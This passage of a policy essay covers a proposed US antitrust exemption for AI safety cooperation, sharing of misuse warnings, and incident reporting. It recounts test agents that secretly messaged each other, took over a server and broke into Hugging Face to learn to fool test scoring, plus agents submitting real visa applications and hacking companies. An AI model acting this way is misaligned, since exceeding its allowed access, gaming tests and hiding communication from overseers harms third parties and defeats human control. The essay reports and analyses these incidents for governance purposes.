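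OpenAI has therefore confirmed that the talks took place and roughly when they began. Lehane compared them to safety cooperation among airlines, but the story does not list the subjects discussed or mention any exchange of warnings about users. Other details come only from unnamed people. In The Information, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had discussed an industry standards body before Amodei's essay appeared, and *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* added that they hoped to launch it by early 2027.

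Lehane also said that the companies did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. This seems to conflict with Meserole's testimony three months earlier, but both could be true. Companies can probably compare safety tests under existing law, while an agreement to cut off a distiller or delay a new model would carry much more legal risk. Lehane also had a reason to sound confident, because he was publicly describing talks with OpenAI's closest competitors. OpenAI has not said whether these talks are part of the Forum's exchange. If they are separate, the Forum's limits on how members may use shared information may not apply.

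## Should AI developers get an antitrust exemption for safety cooperation?

OpenAI says that rival AI companies can cooperate on safety under existing law. Anthropic has asked for an antitrust exemption, and members of Congress from both parties had already proposed one. On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the Senate. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsored it in the House.

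The Act would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about certain AI risks, most of which is probably lawful already. It would also protect companies that agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI, provided they first notify the Justice Department. Most of the serious disagreement concerns this second protection, which would permit agreements that a court might otherwise condemn outright.

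### What the Act protects

Both clauses apply only to six listed risks. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Listed risk | Example |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an entity one of them controls, steals, distills, weaponizes or develops AI in a way that significantly threatens national security | A military laboratory trains a model on answers taken from an American one |
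| AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A model helps a group grow a dangerous virus |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health | An AI agent shuts down a water plant |
| AI substantially weakens people's ability to monitor, restrict or switch it off | A model disables the software that monitors it |
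| AI improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above | A model redesigns its own training and escapes oversight |
| AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits one of the four countries | A flaw lets outsiders copy a whole model |

The list leaves out fraud, child abuse images and covert political networks, which are most of what social media platforms warn each other about. Ordinary antitrust law would still apply to a developer that told a rival about a fake charity. It would also apply to one that reported an American startup for distillation, unless the copying created one of the listed dangers.

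Companies must also act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk, though the Act lets an "insubstantial part" of the action serve other purposes. Distillation will test this definition, because a developer that helps stop a Chinese imitator protects both national security and its own prices. The Act refers to purposes, not effects, so a court would more likely ask what the company was trying to do, with internal emails as the main evidence. If the court instead counted every commercial benefit, the exemption would exclude the sponsors' main example.

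The exemption is an *affirmative defense*, so a defendant must show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for the purpose the exemption covers. This requirement guards against abuse, but it also makes the exemption less useful to small organizations, because a defense that depends on motives will rarely end a lawsuit before the two sides have exchanged documents. GARM, the advertising alliance that X sued, closed within days because it couldn't afford to fight. A defense that it could prove only after a year or two of litigation might not have saved it.

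The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction. The exemption fails if the companies cannot prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General shows that their conduct, however well meant, is reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. For example, an agreement to hold back a model that finds software flaws might leave hospitals without a tool they need to repair their systems. A judge would then have to decide a disputed question about AI safety, probably quickly.

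A month earlier, in June, Latta proposed a version with different safeguards as an amendment to the annual defense bill, published by the House Rules Committee as *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would have required companies to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and either agency could have sought an injunction. Companies would also have lost the exemption if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith, whereas the July text leaves that question to the court. The June delay clause protected exchanges of information for "coordinating strategies" to delay AI, while the July clause protects the agreements themselves. These changes favored the companies, although the drafters also reduced some of the risks.

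### The secret notice

Before companies start a joint delay, they must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice that describes the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't need the department's approval, and they don't have to wait for an answer. The Act sets no maximum length for a delay.

The Act requires the department to withhold the entire notice from the public. Some secrecy is justified, since a notice might describe an unfixed weakness or a capability that criminals would seek out. But the department could usually publish the companies' names and the length of the delay without helping an attacker.

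The Act preserves the right of customers and competitors to sue over conduct outside the exemption, but that right is much less useful if they never learn of the agreement. Unless the companies announce a delay, a customer will see only that three new models are late, which often happens for ordinary reasons. The Justice Department would be the only outside check in most cases, and the public couldn't tell how many notices it had received or whether it had objected to any.

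Secrecy also creates an opening for government pressure. An official who knows which models the companies are withholding, and can sue them over it, has leverage to ask for a longer delay or an unrelated favor. Under the Act, the department may use a notice only to decide on an injunction, which rules this out on paper. If an official ignored the rule, users would have even less evidence than the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* had.

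### The list of forbidden conduct

The Act's information clause expressly does not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolizing, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. The delay clause has no such list. In its summary, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), the Office of Senator Jim Banks says that the bill "explicitly prohibits" most of this conduct, but does not mention that the prohibition applies only to the information clause.

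The omission may be deliberate. A joint delay restricts output by definition, and an agreement to give a model only to trusted customers looks a lot like a boycott of everyone else. If the whole list applied to the delay clause, it could remove much of the protection.

But when Congress attaches a limit to one clause and leaves it off the next, courts often infer that the omission was deliberate. A defendant could therefore argue that the delay clause permits companies to jointly refuse to serve a particular reseller, because refusing is a way of "limiting" the "use" of AI. The companies would still have to prove an exclusive safety purpose, which should defeat plain price-fixing. The argument is much stronger for boycotts and dividing up customers, where safety and commercial motives are harder to separate. Congress could fix most of this problem by applying the ban on price-fixing and price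 exchanges to both clauses, and by stating which refusals to serve customers it means to allow.

### Sharing a banned customer's details

Suppose a developer finds that one customer has used 300 accounts to extract its model's reasoning. The developer closes the accounts and sends the email addresses and payment details to two rivals.

The information clause protects this only if the exchange relates to a listed risk. The entry on foreign countries covers distillation by a government or by an entity that a government owns, controls or directs, and a private Chinese startup may be neither. Because the Act treats mass querying to copy a model as unauthorized access, the developers could instead argue that a copy without safeguards creates a substantial risk of helping someone build a weapon. They probably wouldn't have to be right about this customer, as long as they acted in good faith.

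The rivals must use the details only for security and have "reasonable internal controls" against other uses. Their fraud teams could search for matching accounts, but their sales teams couldn't use the list to find out who buys from a competitor. Each rival would then decide on its own whether to refuse the customer. If all three agreed to refuse, the information clause wouldn't cover the agreement, because it doesn't permit boycotts. They would have to file a notice and rely on the delay clause.

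The exemption covers only antitrust law. Unlike section 314(b), the law for banks, it would not protect a company from lawsuits over the disclosure itself. Developers' lawyers would still have to consider European and US privacy law before sharing even an email address. For account details, privacy law may well be a bigger obstacle than antitrust law.

The Act also gives little protection to a customer who is wrongly flagged, such as a university running a large experiment. Unlike Lantern, the Act doesn't require recipients to review each case before acting on a warning, and it doesn't require anyone to tell the customer or withdraw a mistaken warning. Developers could adopt Lantern's rules voluntarily, or Congress could make the exemption depend on following them.

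### Holding back a model for 60 days

In this example, three developers have built models that are unusually good at breaking into computer systems. They agree that for 60 days they will offer the models only to companies that defend critical infrastructure.

Without the Act, this is very risky, because three competitors have agreed to restrict what they sell, and the Supreme Court's decision against the engineers' society makes it hard to defend such an agreement on public safety grounds. Under the Act, they would send the Justice Department a notice naming the risk (an offensive cyber weapon) and the restriction (60 days, selected customers only), and could begin the same afternoon.

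Suppose the third developer's model won't be ready for 50 days. In a 60-day pause, it would give up only ten days of sales, while each of the others would give up 60 and lose its lead. If one of the third developer's executives has written that the pause is a chance to catch up, the company will struggle to prove that safety was its exclusive purpose. The Act puts the burden of proof on each company that claims the exemption, but it describes the agreement as having a single purpose, so it isn't clear whether the other two would keep their protection.

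A legal challenge might come too late to matter because sixty days is short for an antitrust case, though the Attorney General could ask a judge for a quick temporary order. Customers who learned of the agreement afterward could sue and, if they won, recover three times their losses.

Other developers could still release whatever they liked. If a fourth company launched a similar model on the tenth day, the pause would mostly shift customers to that company, and the Attorney General might argue that the pause was increasing risk by giving a less careful competitor the advantage.

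### The case for an exemption

Tim Schnabel, president of the Law Reform Institute, and Dan Crane, an antitrust scholar, made the fullest argument for the bill in Just Security in August 2026. They are not neutral, because they drafted a proposal on the subject through the institute in 2025, and the institute gave the sponsors' offices input on the bill.

Schnabel and Crane begin with a researcher who discovers a flaw that probably affects a rival's model and would like to contact someone there the same day. The law is too unclear for a company lawyer to approve this quickly, so a busy researcher may not ask. Schnabel and Crane would welcome agency guidance like the 2014 statement on cyber threats, but they think companies also need a law, as they did for cyber threats.

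Their argument for the delay clause is that no company has much reason to delay a release alone. Chinese developers can copy an American model once it is widely available, and access to any one of several comparable models may be enough. Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and now lead by four to six months. If copying begins at public release and takes that long, a 60-day limited release would give trusted defenders six to eight months with the model before a copy appeared. But if one developer releases early, copying starts then, and the others have given up sales for little benefit.

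This assumes that the trusted customers don't leak access and that Chinese developers depend heavily on copying. The first assumption is doubtful. According to Schnabel and Crane, Anthropic initially released its Mythos model only to selected partners, and the government put export controls on Mythos and the more constrained Fable for 18 days. Yet White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the Chinese company Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model.

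Schnabel and Crane also point to government testing. An executive order set up a voluntary 30-day review of new models before release, after reports that the administration had considered 90 days. A company might be willing to give the government more time but fear losing ground to rivals that don't. An agreement among the companies would solve that problem. A law requiring the longer review would solve it too, and would also bind companies that prefer not to take part.

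Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a broader case in September, calling for an intentional slowdown of AI development and an antitrust exemption so that competitors could work together on it, Reuters reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). He said that AI agents could become capable of shutting down the internet in as little as six months. The delay clause would allow much of what he wants, since it covers limits on development and training as well as release. But a general slowdown would qualify less easily than a pause on a single model, because the companies would have to name a specific risk and the scope of the restriction in advance.

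The bill has unusually varied supporters. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the America First Policy Institute and Google among the supporters, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent." This is one of the better arguments for the information clause, because if developers still shared little after Congress had removed the antitrust risk, the explanation would have to be commercial rivalry, privacy law or lack of interest.

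### The case against

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded to Amodei's proposal within days, though he did not name Anthropic and said he was giving a personal opinion. Speaking at Georgetown University on September 15, Ferguson said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off." According to Godoy, he reasoned that regulation would keep new competitors out, while the exemption would free established companies from competing with one another.

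This is a stronger objection to Amodei's overall program than to the Act, which contains no licensing rules or other barriers to entry. A startup could use the exemption on the same terms as Google. But the delay clause would mainly benefit the leading companies, because a pause among small developers would hardly reduce any listed risk. Ferguson's agency had also just settled with advertising agencies over a shared "Brand Safety Floor". If competitors can collude by agreeing on a standard for safe advertising, he would understandably distrust competitors who want to agree on one for safe AI.

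Two Republican senators objected on the same day, according to *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026). Banks is also a Republican, so the party is divided on the issue. The administration then took a harder line. In October, Law360 reported under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors.

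Critics on the left reached a similar conclusion. In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse", although they accept that the companies should hold safety talks and propose a way to structure them. The critics may be wrong about the companies' motives, but a sincere agreement can have the same terms as a self-serving one, and three leaders that slow down together keep their positions either way. The "exclusive purpose" test is therefore the most important safeguard in the bill, and it is also difficult for a court to apply.

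In a lawsuit described in the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), chatbot subscribers alleged on September 18, 2026, that company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The subscribers have one advantage that X lacked in its suit against advertisers, because antitrust law most clearly protects customers who pay for a worse product.

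Proving an agreement will be harder. Under *Twombly*, similar behavior isn't enough, and several executives may favor a slowdown because they have all read the same worrying test results. Public statements can still be evidence, because an executive who says the company will slow down if its rivals do comes close to making them an offer.

The Act would probably not have helped the defendants. To use the delay clause, they would have had to file a notice beforehand, and to claim the defense, they would in effect have had to admit that they had an agreement. Still, the suit supports Schnabel and Crane on one point, which is that friendly guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

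### Waiting for a waiver, or doing without

OpenAI's position differs from Anthropic's. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work does not need to wait for a waiver, according to the same Associated Press report, and its policy chief has said much the same about the company's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, agrees in part. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argues that existing arrangements, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight, give AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

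The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts from across the political spectrum whether AI developers should get an antitrust exemption for safety cooperation, and published their answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, though prompt answers to companies' requests for advice would help, and warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, and said that agencies can easily withdraw bad guidance. At least one would accept an exemption, arguing that explicit coordination without clear rules could become "a slippery slope."

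The Chamber did not say how many experts replied, so the answers are more a collection of informed opinions than a poll. It also asked only about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The answers are therefore relevant to the delay clause but are little evidence on whether developers should be free to exchange warnings.

Guidance is also poorly suited to the case the Chamber described. One respondent pointed out that the engineers' decision arguably prevents agencies and courts from accepting safety as a reason to suppress competition. If so, an agency could promise not to sue over a 60-day pause but could not make it lawful, and a subscriber could still sue. Experts who want guidance but no exemption must either believe that a pause can be defended on ordinary competitive grounds or accept that companies will rarely agree to one.

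Guidance would probably be enough for most exchanges of jailbreaks and other technical warnings. A narrow law like the information clause would do little harm if companies had to review the accusations they received. The delay clause is riskier because the public would have to trust competitors to restrict their own products in secret, with one government department watching. Publishing the bare facts of each notice, limiting how long a delay can last and restoring the FTC's role would remove much of the risk. Without those changes, a government that thinks a model is too dangerous to release would do better to order the delay itself, openly and for every developer.

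### Progress in Congress

Supporters have tried to attach the exemption to the defense authorization bill, which Congress passes almost every year and which often carries unrelated measures. Latta's June amendment was one attempt. A Senate amendment to the defense bill also contained a section with nearly the same title as the Act, according to the text on the government's govinfo site. The Senate ordered that amendment "to lie on the table", meaning it was available for a later vote, not rejected.

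In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that the exemption was later dropped. A day earlier, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had described the chance of any action on AI before the November elections as essentially gone, though a few senators were still trying.

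By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress does not appear to have enacted the exemption by early December 2026.

The same defense bill may also extend the 2015 cyber exemption on which the sponsors modeled the Act. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use it to extend that law through 2035, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. A temporary extension keeps the law in force only until December 11. The AI bill borrows some of its definitions from the 2015 law, including what counts as an antitrust law, so a lapse could create needless arguments about what those definitions mean. Unlike the 2015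 law, the AI bill has no expiry date, so companies would not face repeated renewals, but Congress would have no deadline for reviewing whether the exemption had worked.

### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to launch a standards body by early 2027 without waiting for Congress. It was still a plan in early December, and the companies have not publicly described how it would work.

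The body's legal risk would depend mainly on whether its standards were binding. If it published a common test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and each company decided what to do with the result, the arrangement would resemble ordinary standard-setting, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason. One of the Chamber's respondents thought that a standards organization could deal with safety concerns effectively under current law. If members promised not to release a model that failed the test, they would be agreeing to limit their products and would need the delay clause much more.

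John Connell, Google's head of government affairs for the United States and Canada, said that the Act would let the industry "collaborate on much-needed standards and benchmarks". The information clause covers joint testing and evaluation of the listed risks. But a permanent body would struggle to meet the exclusive-purpose test if it also wrote rules on copyright or customer service, so its founders would have good reason to keep its work narrow.

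The body would also have to avoid a repeat of the *Hydrolevel* case, in which a competitor's employee helped turn a voluntary boiler code against a smaller rival. Three companies that write a safety test could, even unintentionally, favor their own models. Startups and developers of downloadable models would be most at risk, since customers or insurers might reject a model that failed. Giving these developers seats on the committees and publishing the reasons for each standard would reduce that risk, and the founders can do both without an exemption.

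## Which lessons from platforms carry over to AI monitoring?

AI developers have to watch for customers who may try to use a model for fraud or something worse, and also for the model itself, which may do something nobody asked it to do. Platforms have long experience with bad customers but almost none with software that breaks the rules by itself.

In October 2026, the US government distinguished AI agents that overstep on their own from people who misuse AI. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents (programs that take actions themselves to pursue a goal) seriously overstep their operator's limits, although neither the operator nor an attacker told them to. A criminal who tricks a model into writing malicious software doesn't cause a control incident. Hoefer (2026),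 in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a likely example that Anthropic had disclosed. A model being tested was told to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August.

Monitoring AI for misuse is close to what Lantern's members already do. But a platform can usually see the abusive picture or message, while an AI developer often sees only a question and must guess what the person will do with the answer.

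Misbehaving AI agents are only a little like a network of fake accounts, in that they may work together and hide it. A developer can read its agents' records and switch them all off, which no platform can do to the staff of a troll farm. A developer that warns others about its own model is also reporting itself, whereas a platform's warning accuses an outsider. Airlines are a better comparison because they have to report their own near-collisions.

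### Four conditions for sharing warnings about misuse

Sharing between platforms has worked best when the companies agreed on what they were looking for, the recipient could check what was shared, mistakes were easy to correct, and everyone trusted whoever kept the list. Lists of child abuse images come closest to meeting all four conditions. Nobody has tested the conditions as a set, and Lantern's account signals have helped police protect a child despite meeting them less well. The conditions are still a reasonable way to sort the warnings that AI developers might exchange.

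| Condition | Known jailbreak prompt | Account details of a suspected abuser | Suspicion about a biology question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies agree on what counts? | Mostly | Yes for fraud or child abuse, no for "suspicious" use | No |
| Can the recipient check it? | Yes, by trying it on its own model | Only if the person also did something wrong there | Hardly, without reading the conversation |
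| Are mistakes cheap to correct? | Yes | Not after several companies have closed accounts | No, because nobody can disprove a suspicion |
| Is there a trusted custodian? | The Frontier Model Forum, for its members | Lantern for child abuse, no equivalent for most other misuse | No |

Jailbreaks pass the test fairly easily, though a recipient has to interpret the check with care. A prompt that defeats one company's model may fail on another's, so a failed trial doesn't prove the warning wrong. Mistakes can also do some harm, since a filter trained on a jailbreak disguised as a short story may start refusing novelists. But the company can adjust the filter in an afternoon, and it hasn't accused anyone of abuse. Outsiders have less reason than members to trust the custodian, because the Forum publishes so little about its exchange.

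Whether other companies can use shared account details to confirm abuse for themselves depends on the accusation. In the fake-charity example, they would know what to look for but might find only a harmless request for a logo. Each would then have to decide whether to trust the first company's judgment, and the more often they trusted it, the closer they would come to a common blacklist.

### A researcher loses access everywhere

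Suspicion about a biology question fails all four conditions. Suppose a virologist is applying for a grant to monitor bird flu on poultry farms. Her application has to explain what the monitoring would look for, so she asks developer A's chatbot what would make the virus more dangerous to people. A's software flags the conversation. A reviewer with no training in biology sees an alarming question from a personal email address, closes the account and sends the address to three other developers, tagged as a biological weapons concern.

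The other developers check their own records before acting, as Lantern's rules require. They find that she has been asking about viruses for months, as virologists do. Reviewers who are already worried see this as confirmation, so all three developers close her accounts too. The independent check that protects people in Lantern has made things worse here, because the evidence that would explain away the suspicion also seems to confirm it.

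When dangerous users are rare, even an accurate monitoring system can flag mostly harmless people. Suppose a million people ask AI models about biology in a year, and ten of them want to hurt someone. A system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand will flag nine dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its flags are wrong. Agreement from a second company would add little evidence if both used similar software.

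A user wrongly banned by several AI companies would have to appeal to each one separately, like the support-group owner wrongly tagged for grooming. She could run an open-weight model herself, but so could a terrorist, who could also open a new account with a different email address. The ban would therefore burden an honest person who wants to keep using her own name more than it would burden someone who planned ahead.

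AI safeguards have also blocked legitimate users without any shared list. When Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, was investigating a break-in in July 2026, the safeguards on commercial models initially blocked its security staff, according to SecurityBrief UK. The staff used open-source models instead. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a program that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models (OpenAI, 2026).

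That program suggests that developers would do better to share clearances, with the customer's consent, than suspicions. A university could confirm that the virologist works in a laboratory with safety approval, any developer could check this, and the clearance would lapse when she left. Independent researchers and scientists at poorer institutions would find it harder to get a clearance, so developers would need another route for them. If a user instead writes that he wants to poison people, the developer should tell the police, who can investigate him, rather than rival companies, which can only close his accounts.

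### What prompts reveal

People write most social media posts for an audience, but they may ask a chatbot about a symptom they haven't mentioned to their spouse, or whether they still believe in God, because they think nobody else is reading. Prompts can therefore reveal what someone is considering as well as what they have done. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists the balance between "comprehensive user data" and privacy as an unsolved question.

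Companies could reduce the risks by sharing less information. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends anonymizing and aggregating incident details and restricting who can see them. This would work well for jailbreaks or descriptions of new kinds of fraud, but it can't work for a blacklist, because the recipient has to know whom to block.

The categories that put people on a blacklist can also expand. If developers began with biological weapons, they would face requests to add hacking, then extremism, and "extremism" could come to include a student who asks a chatbot to explain a manifesto. The terrorism database expanded similarly. Its members could at least look at the film when they found a match, while members of an AI blacklist would have only a name and a tag. Developers who want to share names should therefore limit the exchange to specific, confirmed acts, set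 an expiry date, and give the people listed notice and a way to appeal, both of which Lantern still lacks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of misbehaving models is the break-in that Hugging Face's staff were investigating. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were not supposed to be able to communicate with one another, but about 1,200 found a way. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

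Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as written. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scoring, and less to steal answers. Some noted that the attack was outside their assignment but joined in anyway. The agents divided up work and took instructions from each other, but this gained them nothing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its scoring software didn't include the check they were trying to get around.

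Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts, though they say these tools were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They did not examine how OpenAI's staff responded to earlier signs, so the account of who knew what comes mostly from OpenAI.

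### Who knew what, and when

The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents in training runs were leaving each other messages on an internal server and had reached the internet | One internal team saw some of this |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to agents that were using the server as a message board during a test | On-call staff, who advised that the test did not have to stop |
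| July 5–7 | Responders found that agents had taken control of the server. OpenAI repaired it, reported a flaw to the software's maker, JFrog, and resumed testing | The security team, but its leaders did not know about the message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data | Hugging Face knew that AI agents were responsible, but not whose |
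| July 20 | The two companies compared evidence and found the link | Both companies |

OpenAI therefore had most of the warning signs but had not connected them. A team knew about the unauthorized messages in May, and responders learned of the message board in June, but the leaders who handled the July repair didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

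OpenAI and Hugging Face made the link by exchanging information, as platforms do. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Each company had seen only part of the evidence, as Facebook and the forums had with the Russian operation on more than 30 platforms.

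### What a duty to warn would have changed

A duty to warn other companies would probably have helped less in early July than it first appears. If OpenAI had been obliged to tell outsiders about the server on July 6, it would have told them the problem was fixed. It believed this itself, and it restarted the tests the next day. It did warn JFrog, but the agents used a different flaw two days later. Hugging Face had no particular reason to think it was a target.

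A warning in late May could have been more useful, because it would have been about the agents' behavior rather than a single flaw. OpenAI later found that agents had used six Hugging Face users' publicly exposed access tokens on May 26, though it has no evidence connecting this to the July attack. If OpenAI had noticed at the time and told Hugging Face, the site could have searched for exposed tokens and canceled them more than six weeks before the break-in. The July agents started with 14 such tokens, but they also exploited flaws that Hugging Face didn't know about, so canceling the tokens might only have delayed them.

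Other AI developers could have gained more, because a developer who learned that agents were leaving messages on a shared server could have checked its own servers the same day. The problem was not limited to OpenAI. Merken and Scarcella (2026) note in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that Anthropic also reported that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

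If Hugging Face had sent AI developers the traces it had on July 16, after the attack, OpenAI might have recognized them immediately. Instead, OpenAI took four more days, during which its agents took control of part of its own research system on July 19. OpenAI also found that agents in the attack had used accounts on four other services. It contacted the services' owners directly, and they had to rely on OpenAI to find out.

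US law required little of this. Merken and Scarcella found no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behavior that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Several existing rules, such as those on data breaches and investors' losses, cover only some cases. On June 25, the day before the agents first took control of OpenAI's server, a House member introduced a bill to make reporting mandatory, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026) describes an AI Incident Reporting Act with a seven-day deadline and fines of up to $2 million. The act would cover attempts to evade controls or gain unauthorized access.

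Under that deadline, the June 27 alert would have led to a report by July 4, a week before the break-in, if the on-call staff had recognized it as reportable. But the report would have gone to the Commerce Department, which would have had 48 hours to inform Congress in the most serious cases. As described, the bill would not have gotten a warning to Hugging Face.

A deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't make discovery faster. In July an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and that the police objected to the delay of about two months. Most of that delay came before any such deadline would have started.

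### Fewer privacy problems, more legal ones

Reports about misbehaving models raise fewer privacy concerns because they mostly describe software in a test. They don't have to include customers' names, and nobody loses an account because of a mistaken report. They can still contain personal data. The agents in July used credentials belonging to real Hugging Face users, and the records of an agent that misbehaves while working for a customer may include that customer's documents. A company can usually remove such details without making the warning less useful.

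Commercial secrets are much harder to remove. OpenAI's account revealed that the company had a powerful research model it had never meant to release. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues quote no more than 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning and had them paraphrase others. A competitor could learn from a detailed report how a company trains and tests its models, and a criminal could learn where its defenses are weak.

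The legal risk is larger still, because a good report explains when staff first saw the problem and why they didn't act, and a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove the same things. Merken and Scarcella note that the Justice Department could argue that a company recklessly allowed its AI system to commit a crime. OpenAI's disclosure that a team saw unauthorized internet access in late May helps other developers understand the failure, but a cautious lawyer would have wanted to delete it.

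### How aviation gets people to report near misses

Aviation faced a similar problem in December 1974, when a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

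The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the industry send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details, then circulates the lessons. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, does not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty for it.

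The most useful feature of aviation reporting for AI developers may be that pilots don't need their airline's permission to report. In late May, knowledge in one OpenAI team didn't reach the people who needed it. If a member of that team could have sent a confidential note to a neutral body, its staff could have called OpenAI's security leaders and asked what they were doing about the message board.

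Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. Many airlines fly similar aircraft into the same airports, so a report with the names removed could have come from any of them. Only a handful of companies run thousands of agents on unreleased models, so any usefully detailed report about the message board would have narrowed the source to those few. The custodian could combine several reports before publishing, but this would delay the warning.

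Aviation also handles crashes differently from near misses, which are reported confidentially. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents and has legal powers to obtain evidence. Its findings on the cause can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though victims can still sue and prove their case in other ways. AI has no comparable system. OpenAI invited the outside researchers, who acknowledge that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to OpenAI's terms and demanded "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". That criticism is fair, but without a legal requirement, the realistic alternative was probably no outside investigation.

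If AI developers followed the aviation model, the sighting in late May would have been reported confidentially as a near miss, and the break-in would have led to a compulsory investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed something close to the compulsory investigation. Under this proposal, companies would log every incident and have the worst examined in depth, ideally by independent researchers.

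### Who should run an exchange?

Three kinds of organization could receive and pass on such warnings. The ratings in the table are judgments based on how similar bodies have worked for platforms.

| | Industry body | Government clearinghouse | Independent nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast among members who know each other | Slower, unless it has staff on call | Depends on funding and staff |
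| Coverage | Members only | Every company in one country, if the law compels them | Anyone who joins, including victims |
| Independence from government | Good, apart from informal pressure | None | Good if the government doesn't control its budget |
| Appeal for a flagged user | Weak, since the body works for the companies | Possible in court, if there is an official decision | Possible if its rules provide for it |

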